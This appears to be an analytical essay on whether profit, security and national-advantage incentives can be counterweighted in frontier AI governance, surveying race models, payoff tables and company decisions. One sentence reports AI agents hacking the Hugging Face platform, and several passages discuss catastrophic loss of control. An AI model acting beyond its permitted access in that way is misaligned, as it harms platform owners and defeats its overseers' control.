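# Can the incentives of profit, security and national advantage be counterweighted in the governance of frontier AI?

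## The three incentives and what a counterweight would have to do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had the three highest scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Developing such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months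 ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Governing these companies largely means influencing four recurring decisions: how fast to train the next model, how long to test it, whether to release it, and whether to halt when something looks wrong. Caution takes time in each of them, and weeks matter when rivals are a few months apart. Companies have made different choices about testing. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was giving its evaluators days with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Two months earlier, Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week of tests because its safety staff feared that the model could help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025),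 drawing on Bloomberg, adds that competitors were rushing to release their own models at the time and that Amodei was closing a large funding round. Anthropic released the model after the tests showed it was weaker than feared.

The developer and, to some extent, its home country gain from speed, but much of the risk falls on other people. Whether any institution can get decision-makers to weigh that risk in the four decisions depends on what they stand to gain.

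### How profit, security and national advantage bear on a decision

Profit most clearly affects how fast companies choose to train. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes its prospectus as warning investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. A rumour alone can prompt a company to act. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, OpenAI set a model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, after seeing talk online that Anthropic had already solved it.

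But a careful company can also sell more. A business that acts on a model's answers can lose money when they are wrong, so reliability is a selling point. According to a comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, developers will also want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island reactor accident because of the backlash from the public and regulators.

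Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a strategy he calls a "race to the top". A company that behaves responsibly attracts the best recruits, the recruits tell the firms they turned down why, and those firms copy the practice. He concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi builds on that concession to object that a careful leader draws its rivals into both races at once, which is a bad bargain if the standard at the top is still far too low. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The mechanism is still plausible for practices that recruits and customers can see, but it is much weaker for risks that neither would notice before the damage was done.

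Security, meaning a government's military and intelligence needs, affects decisions about whether to release a system and on what terms. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Anthropic lost a customer, but Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. Governments also have security reasons for care, since an AI system that escapes its operators' control may do damage in its own country. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that work through long tasks without supervision, hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Two months later the White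 House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither government would need such a hotline if it feared only the other's intentions.

National advantage means a country's economic and strategic position relative to its rivals, and it most affects the decision whether to halt AI development. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. This is a conjecture about how officials would reason, but there is already evidence that could feed the fear of falling behind. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no safety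 tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company might have run tests without disclosing them, and that the uncertainty itself strengthened the case of Americans who wanted to cut corners.

Even the pursuit of national advantage gives a reason for caution, because a country can lose its lead if a rival steals its models. One of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next training run in late 2026 was to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

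### Who bears the harm

Each incentive can therefore favour safety or work against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Decision-makers can still be expected to take too little care, because some of the harm from their decisions falls on other people, which economists call an externality.

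Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a company $100 million in sales and prevent $500 million of expected damage, of which the company would bear $50 million. The company skips the test because the lost sales exceed its own share of the damage. It can make this choice without being reckless or mistaken about the risk, even though the test would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure and one of the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, arrive late, or are hard to trace to their source, as is true of many potential harms from AI. Their example is an AI system that produces sexual images of real people without consent. The victims suffer distress and damage to their lives although they had no part in the sale, and the cost of developing the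 product doesn't include that harm.

Competition adds a second problem. In a race, the first to arrive wins a large prize, so each developer gains by going faster than its rivals. A firm that delays a release for further tests risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off between countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures if they believe others are not adopting comparable ones. These claims are rightly conditional, because the review gathers arguments and studies that point in this direction but does not estimate how much testing companies forgo. It also reports that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on how well these work over the long term.

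### Two firms

A small example shows why the second problem is hard to escape even for two firms that would both prefer to be careful. Each firm chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or fast. The numbers are arbitrary units of whatever the firms value, after subtracting each firm's own share of the risk.

| | Firm B careful | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
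| Firm A fast | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets 6 by being careful and 8 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being careful and 4 by being fast. A gets 2 more by being fast in either case, so it does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both end up fast with 4 each, when both could have had 6 by being careful. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A firm's payoff would fall from 4 to 2 if it tried unilateral restraint, which means slowing down or adding safeguards without any assurance that rivals will do the same.

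The firms could promise each other to be careful, but a firm whose promise was believed would do better by breaking it, since 8 is more than 6. Economists call the difficulty of making a promise believable when one will later gain by breaking it a commitment problem. The safety policy that Anthropic revised in early 2026 has an escape clause that reflects this problem. According to Axios, the company would delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

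Now suppose that going fast carries a charge, whether a fine, a tax or a bill for damages. With a charge of 3, a fast firm gets 5 against a careful rival and 1 against a fast one, while a careful firm still gets 6 and 2. Care is now better whatever the rival does, so both firms end up careful. Any charge above 2 has this effect, because going fast gains a firm exactly 2 before the charge. A charge of 1 reduces the firms' profits, but both still go fast, so a penalty that is too small produces no extra care in this example.

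Suppose instead that there is no charge, but outrunning a careful rival yields 5 rather than 8, perhaps because customers distrust the hurried product or the rival catches up within weeks. Against a careful rival, a firm now gets 6 from care and 5 from speed. Against a fast rival, it still gets 2 from care and 4 from speed. There are two equilibria, one in which both firms are careful and one in which both are fast, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A puts the probability that B will be careful at *p*, A expects 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from care and 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from speed, so care is better when *p* exceeds two-thirds. Both firms will therefore choose care without any threat of punishment if each has good grounds for confidence in the other. A promise between them is believable, because a firm that expects its rival to keep the promise does best by keeping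 it too.

If each firm in the original table instead gets 7 when both are fast, because the public bears most of the damage, the firms prefer racing together to being careful together. They then have no use for assurance or a pact, and only someone who counts the public's losses has a reason to intervene.

Much of the disagreement about AI policy is arguably about which of these tables resembles the industry. Public statements do not settle the question. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours. An opinion piece by Kim that month was titled *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Executives in the first table would talk like this because they would rather have 6 than 4. So would executives in the second,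 who need only assurance. Executives in the last table might say the same things for the sake of their reputation, since they would lose little by saying them.

### Four ways to act, and a test

A counterweight is an institution or rule that changes a developer's payoff, the information it has or who makes its decisions, so that those decisions take long-term harm into account. The two-firm example suggests four ways to do this.

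- Changing payoffs alters the numbers in the table. Liability for damage lowers the reward for haste, and a subsidy for safety work raises the reward for care.
- Changing who decides leaves the money as it was but hands the choice to people who count more than money, such as directors with a legal duty to the public.
- Changing what others can see raises *p*. A developer knows what went wrong in training and how a model did on internal tests, and outsiders mostly do not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company, and considers them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.
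- Binding everyone at once removes the two corners of the table in which one firm is careful and the other fast. If a common rule requires care of both, neither has to fear being left with 2.

These differ in which problems they can fix. Better information is enough in the second table, but it doesn't help in the first, where a firm does better by going fast even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. A common rule works in all of them if somebody can enforce it, but enforcement is much harder when the rivals are states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that no government has authority over the countries themselves.

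The test for any such arrangement is whether it led a company to act against its short-term interests, by training later, testing longer, withholding a product or stopping when it would otherwise have gone ahead. Publishing principles or setting up a committee is not enough, because any firm in the tables could do that without giving up much. The test can be hard to apply. When Anthropic announced its delay of at least six weeks, outsiders had only the company's word for the original date, as Tech Trenches pointed out, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day. The test can also miss a success, because a rule that keeps a risky plan from reaching the boardroom leaves no visible decision.

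The evidence on this question comes from several sources. Formal models, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces back to the economics of patent races, derive the consequences of stated assumptions. Experiments such as Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) test how people behave in simplified races. Other evidence comes from the conduct of AI companies, field studies of other hazardous industries, law and the politics around it, and the history of rivalry between states.

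## Formal models of why competing developers hurry

The tables in the previous section used invented payoffs. A formal model starts with assumptions about what developers want and what they can do, and derives their choices from those assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016, presents a model of an AI race that many later studies build on.

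### Skill minus safety

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

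Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. A team that drops all its precautions gains 1 point, so *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 0.1, any team can overtake the most skilled one by being slightly more reckless. If *µ* is 10, dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

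The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about skill. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case resembled AI research at the time, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, both start with safety of 0.8. If one cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth about 0.8 more to it than losing, so the cut gains it 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because disaster becomes one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger, so the team is better off making the cut. The other team has the same incentive, and each can gain by cutting further until both reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%,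 and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had been completely safe.

The same comparison for *n* teams gives a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. More enmity lowers the safety level because winning matters more. More teams also lower it because each team is less likely to win. A team with nine equal rivals has only a 10% chance of winning, so its own carelessness will rarely cause the disaster, but cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

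If each team knows its own skill, *x*, but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Less skilled teams therefore take more risk than skilled ones.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but it must limit its safety to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* in skill and chooses safety *s*, the probability that its win avoids disaster. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so winning would be worth roughly *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* measures how much the runner-up minds losing to the leader. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses safety of *d*/*e*, the highest level that keeps it ahead. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses safety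 of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Averaging over all the possible skill levels gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

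In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. Compared with knowing only their own skill, knowing their rivals' skill as well increases the risk further in the last row but reduces it in the third. This is because a winner that knows only its own skill takes large risks only if it is weak, and since the strongest team wins, every other team must be weak too. When skill is public, the top two teams only need to be close in skill for the winner to take large risks. As skill becomes more important, the chance that all teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

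Adding teams can lower the risk. With *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 4 and each team knowing only its own skill, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

These percentages are not forecasts, and they are high partly because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If such a team had only a 10% chance of causing one, both teams in the first case in the table, with no knowledge of skill, would abandon precautions altogether, because the risk would be too small to outweigh the better chance of winning. The chance of disaster would be 10%, much lower than before, even though the teams took fewer precautions.

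### How much a small lead is worth

In this model, the team with the higher score is certain to win, however small its lead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* makes the related criticism that unrealistic assumptions drive the bleak results of very simple safety-race models.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a similar race between states but let luck affect who wins. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. In their model, a team ahead by 0.5 has a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

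Luck also changes the result about information. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead can settle it. So the claim that openness about capabilities is dangerous holds mainly for highly decisive races.

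This claim is also about skill, and outside assessors can report on other things. The teams in these models know the equilibrium, so they already know how careful their rivals will be. Real developers don't, and the previous section's second table showed that confidence in a rival's care can make a firm careful. An assessor could supply this helpful information and withhold the dangerous kind by confirming that a company completed its tests without publishing how capable the model is. This may be difficult in practice, because safety test results often reveal what a model can do.

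### Racing when the prize has negative value

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a fixed amount of skill. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), instead gives each firm a budget to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety slows the firm down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm.

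When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Suppose, for illustration, that two firms have 50 units each and spend half on speed and half on safety. Total spending on speed is 50 units, and the winner will have put 25 into safety. If five firms instead have 20 units each and spend 14 on speed and 6 on safety, total spending on speed rises to 70, and the winner will have put only 6 into safety. The reason is probably similar to the one in the older model. With more rivals, each firm is more likely to lose the prize and less likely to be the one whose safety work matters.

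Firms can have an incentive to race to AGI even when they would all be better off if nobody reached it. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, that every firm would lose 30 from doom, and that the chance of doom on arrival is 40%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6. But if one of four equally matched firms drops out and the other three will reach AGI anyway at the same risk, it still faces an expected loss of 12 from doom. Staying in gives it a one-in-four chance of winning the race, which raises its expected payoff from −12 to −10.5. All four firms therefore race, although each would prefer the payoff of 0 it would get if nobody did.

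Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above which they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach, that firms do this "because other firms are racing". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also relies on the feature that a catastrophe striking everyone drops out of each player's comparison between racing and waiting.

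Firms in this position, like those in the previous section's first table, would gain from a rule that slows everyone, so their executives can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions to get closer to AGI. Fudenberg and Koh study the same wish for a joint slowdown in a model of two firms.

The critical market size also matters for policies that limit resources such as computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the threshold. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk, because firms can use them for safety as well as speed. A tight cap on a small number of firms can therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. When there are many firms, a cap both delays AGI and makes it safer. One plausible explanation is that a firm that expects to gain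 from AGI spends part of a larger budget on safety to protect that gain, whereas a firm that races only because others do has much less reason to.

Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. That policy would be hard to defend politically, since it amounts to subsidising an oligopoly. The case for it also depends on whether the handful of frontier AI developers is above or below the critical number. That number depends on how large the prize and the disaster are, and people's estimates of both differ by orders of magnitude.

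A public project that puts safety ahead of speed could help in two ways. If it builds AGI first, the first AGI will be safer. It also eases some of the pressure on private firms, which in this model become more cautious when a rival does. (In the first table of the previous section, a firm instead took advantage of a careful rival.) But a public project also adds a competitor, which makes the race riskier, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that cautious public entry helps in some environments. Much would depend on whether the project stayed cautious once it fell behind, and a government that worries about national advantage has its own reasons to hurry.

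### A market in which rivals compete on safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more encouraging result by modelling a different part of the industry, where one company supplies a language model to several firms that build products on it. Tsoy's example is competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or faces a penalty.

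The supplier moves first and decides how much to spend on making the model safer. It then bargains with each agency over the fee for access. The agencies decide how much further safety training to pay for, and finally compete for customers. More safety training makes accidents rarer, though each addition helps less than the one before.

Competition makes agencies spend more on safety in Tsoy's model, unlike in the AGI race, where the desire to beat rivals makes firms neglect safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking business from its competitors. Each agency therefore has a reason to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. If five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs fall in inverse proportion to safety training, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency wants about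 53% more safety training than the joint optimum.

Tsoy's result is that competing firms invest more in safety than the same firms would if they colluded. This is a low bar, because the benchmark is the industry's profit. In the same example, the agencies still want slightly less safety training than would maximise profits and consumers' benefits from the products together, and even that measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Adding firms does not necessarily increase safety either. When the number of agencies goes from two to five, the amount of training that each wants falls by about 17%, because competition reduces the profits that safety protects. The result is therefore compatible with a crowded market investing less than a concentrated one.

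The supplier, meanwhile, may invest too little. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it receives only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates (half, with subscription fees and equal bargaining power). The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone and none pays on behalf of the others. This matters for frontier AI because a developer that sells access to its models is in the supplier's position, while the firms that only customise the model have the strongest incentive to be careful.

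The supplier has one incentive to improve safety that grows with the number of agencies it serves, because an improvement can then earn it more fees. If it serves enough agencies, it may invest so much in safety that they add nothing of their own.

### Which assumptions separate the cases

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that access to the language model never gives one firm enough of an advantage to drive out the others. The race models assume roughly the opposite on both points, and these differences account for most of the disagreement.

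When an accident harms a firm's own customers, the firm loses money and a safer competitor gains. A disaster that harms everyone hurts careful and careless firms alike, so taking precautions gives a firm no advantage. Spending an extra month on safety costs a company about a month of sales when sales are steady, but it can cost the company the entire prize if the first to arrive takes everything.

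Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it first. Deploying early wins a larger share of the market, but the system may be unsafe, and the firm must pay for some of any harm that results. Because the two systems are similar, each firm can also learn from what happens to its rival's. When the probability that a system is unsafe is fairly low, both firms may deploy too early. At higher probabilities, each may instead wait for the other to go first, so that fewer deploy early than would be best for their combined profits. When the probability is high enough, neither deploys early, whether they compete or cooperate.

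In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, firms keep racing even when the prize has negative expected value, because no firm can avoid doom by leaving the race. The cautious firm in the model of Choi and colleagues does gain something by staying out, since it avoids paying for an accident of its own.

Real developers are in several of these situations at once. The same company sells a chatbot to businesses that will leave if the chatbot embarrasses them, and trains its next model in the hope of reaching something far more valuable. It could rationally spend heavily on preventing toxic answers and bad advice while neglecting the risk of losing control of a future system. How serious this is depends partly on how much the work that makes a product reliable also makes a much more capable system safe. If the overlap is large, ordinary customers already fund some protection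 against catastrophe, but if it is small, competition for those customers may draw researchers away from the more dangerous problem.

A first-mover advantage is easier to assume than to measure. Choi and colleagues give three reasons to expect one: early users supply data that improve the product, a laboratory with better models can use them to develop the next ones faster, and customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch. But leads at the frontier have lately lasted only months, which is evidence against a decisive prize for each new model. We can infer little from this about whether AGI would bring such a prize, and the belief that it would is enough to start a race.

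The models show that it is logically consistent for firms to understand the danger and still race towards an outcome that none of them wants. They also rule out some simple generalisations, such as that competition always erodes safety or that a limit on computing power can do no harm. But they cannot show that their assumptions hold. Armstrong and colleagues chose a straight-line trade-off between safety and speed because it is easy to work with, and only evidence about actual development could show whether an extra month of testing reduces risk a lot or hardly at all. The models also assume that developers respond to incentives as the equilibrium requires, which experiments can test.

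## Formal models of what would slow them

Most of the race models described so far treat safety as a choice each developer makes once. Real developers can watch their rivals and react when one speeds up or slows down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when this ability to react is enough for two profit-seeking firms to slow down without a government forcing them to.

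### When two firms will pace each other

In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which stands for progress in controlling AI and in society's readiness for it, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only when the more capable firm is above the level that safety has reached. The disaster's hazard rate, which is its chance per unit of time given that it has not happened yet, stays the same or rises as that firm gets further ahead of safety. Pacing, or developing AI more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up, here means advancing at exactly speed *g*.

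A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of β. Each firm's profits grow at α − β a year if both race at full speed, and at *g*(α − β) if both pace.

With a discount rate of *r*, a profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate *x* forever is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) today. Pacing together is therefore worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) to each firm. Racing brings faster growth but also a risk of losing everything. A constant hazard rate of *h* lowers the value of future profits as much as cutting their growth rate by *h* would, so racing together is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + *h*). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard rises during the race, *h* is the constant rate that would reduce a racing firm's value by the same amount, which Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

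Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed, so *g* is 0.5, and α − β is 0.04 a year. Profits then grow by 4% a year if both firms race and by 2% if both pace. The threshold is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so pacing together pays at least as well as racing together if the effective hazard is 2% a year or more.

This compares two joint outcomes, but each firm chooses alone, and its choice depends on two cutoffs. The lower one is the same 2%. Below it, a firm can guarantee itself more by racing than it would get from joint pacing, so pacing cannot last. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, or 5% a year if α is 0.10. It leaves out β because a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses some of its own growth and is still hurt just as much by its rival's progress. When both firms slow down, each is hurt less by the other's progress, so if β is 0.06, the leader loses 2% a year instead of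 5%.

Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race regardless. Above 5%, a leader would rather slow down for a while even as its rival catches up, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

When safety progresses faster, firms give up less by holding back. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 1% and 2.5%. But the chance of a voluntary slowdown can pass. Firms that are already far ahead of safety may keep racing even when the risk is high, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

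Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, some time after building it. A firm that secretly speeds up then gains a lead before its rival can respond. It keeps that lead because the rival can match its speed but not exceed it. With *g* at 0.5, a one-year lag gives the firm that cheated a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work.

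The firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 10% and a constant hazard of 3% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a lag of up to 4.8 years. If the hazard is 2.2%, the limit falls to about ten months, because firms that only just prefer pacing have little to lose by starting a race. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's pacing proposal could shorten the lag by reporting internal progress before deployment.

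Here, information about a rival's skill deters cheating because both firms know that a cheat would set off a race. That threat is believable in the middle range because racing is also an equilibrium there. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the rival has no chance to respond, the same information could make a developer more reckless.

### How much of the race is due to the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan uses assumed numbers to calculate how much of companies' haste comes from the prize and how much from an externality, the danger each company creates for its rivals.

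In the model, three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period" that runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three. Otherwise, they compete for a prize worth half of their combined value. A head start improves a company's odds, and a company that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning.

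Gan compares this race with a common rule set at the level that maximises the companies' total payoff.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
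| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The first row is an input, and the other rows follow from the model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose 18 months and 75% by judgement for a worked example. Gan sets the value of a head start so that three racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research.

The common rule nearly stops research, but capability still advances because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Delay is worthwhile because safety knowledge builds up month by month. Without this, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and the companies would not slow down, with or without a common rule. The second row suggests that a modest slowdown would not bring most of the benefit, since a year's delay still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

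One company's restraint achieves much less than the common rule. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share alone, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Gan's formulas imply that the restrained company's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%.

A promise by all three to follow the rule wouldn't hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep such a promise because they respond to cheating, but Gan's companies fix their research shares for the whole period and so cannot punish a company that cheats. The two models give different results for voluntary pacing mainly because they differ in how quickly rivals can react.

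Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces the risk moderately. In the figures above, each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If every company must spend 25%, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls from 75% to 53.6%. Part of the benefit is lost because the companies respond to the lower risk by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving less for customers. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% requirement lowers the chance to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on controls and audits, to leave the race as fast as before.

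Gan separates the two causes of haste by looking at how much another month's delay would have to reduce the hazard before a company accepted it. Three companies acting together would demand a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, to make up for receiving their profits a month later. One company's delay protects all three, but the company counts only the benefit to itself, so alone it would demand three times as much, or 0.75 points. The fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

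The prize looks like by far the more important cause, but the size of its effect depends on which cause is removed first. If speed no longer improves a company's odds of winning, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If each company instead first takes full account of the hazard its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the incentive to race for the prize closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap. The order matters so much because each cause magnifies the other. A company that ignores most of the danger it creates will take more risk for the same prize.

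The result also depends on how dangerous the race is assumed to be. When Gan refits the model so that racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces that chance to 3.8%. The prize then accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if removed second and 44% on average, so the externality matters more. If the assumed chance is below about 12%, no positive value for a head start can reproduce the assumed race. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a race at full speed. The model is therefore better evidence that the prize and the externality reinforce each other than that the prize matters more.

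Gan's most surprising result is that open source can slow companies to the coordinated pace without anyone requiring it. Suppose every company immediately publishes each finding about capabilities, so that all of them work from the same frontier. No company can get ahead, so none has a reason to race for the prize. Each company's research also brings forward everyone's arrival, so the company weighs the extra danger against the earlier profits as it would if it were setting a common rule for all of them.

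This ideal is far from what companies call open source today. Companies that publish late keep a head start until they do, and private research restores the incentive to race. The model also omits the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals. It covers only catastrophes in which the developers themselves lose control, not those in which someone else misuses what they publish.

### Making the winner pay or share

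David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of even a very bad catastrophe will not slow the race without a rule. Tan models the last step of a race between two players, when each must decide whether to deploy AGI or let the other do so.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to whichever of two players deploys it first, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses 500. The first to deploy expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10, or −30. A player that lets its rival go first gets no prize and still faces the expected loss of 100. Deploying first is therefore better by 70, although both players would get 0 if neither deployed.

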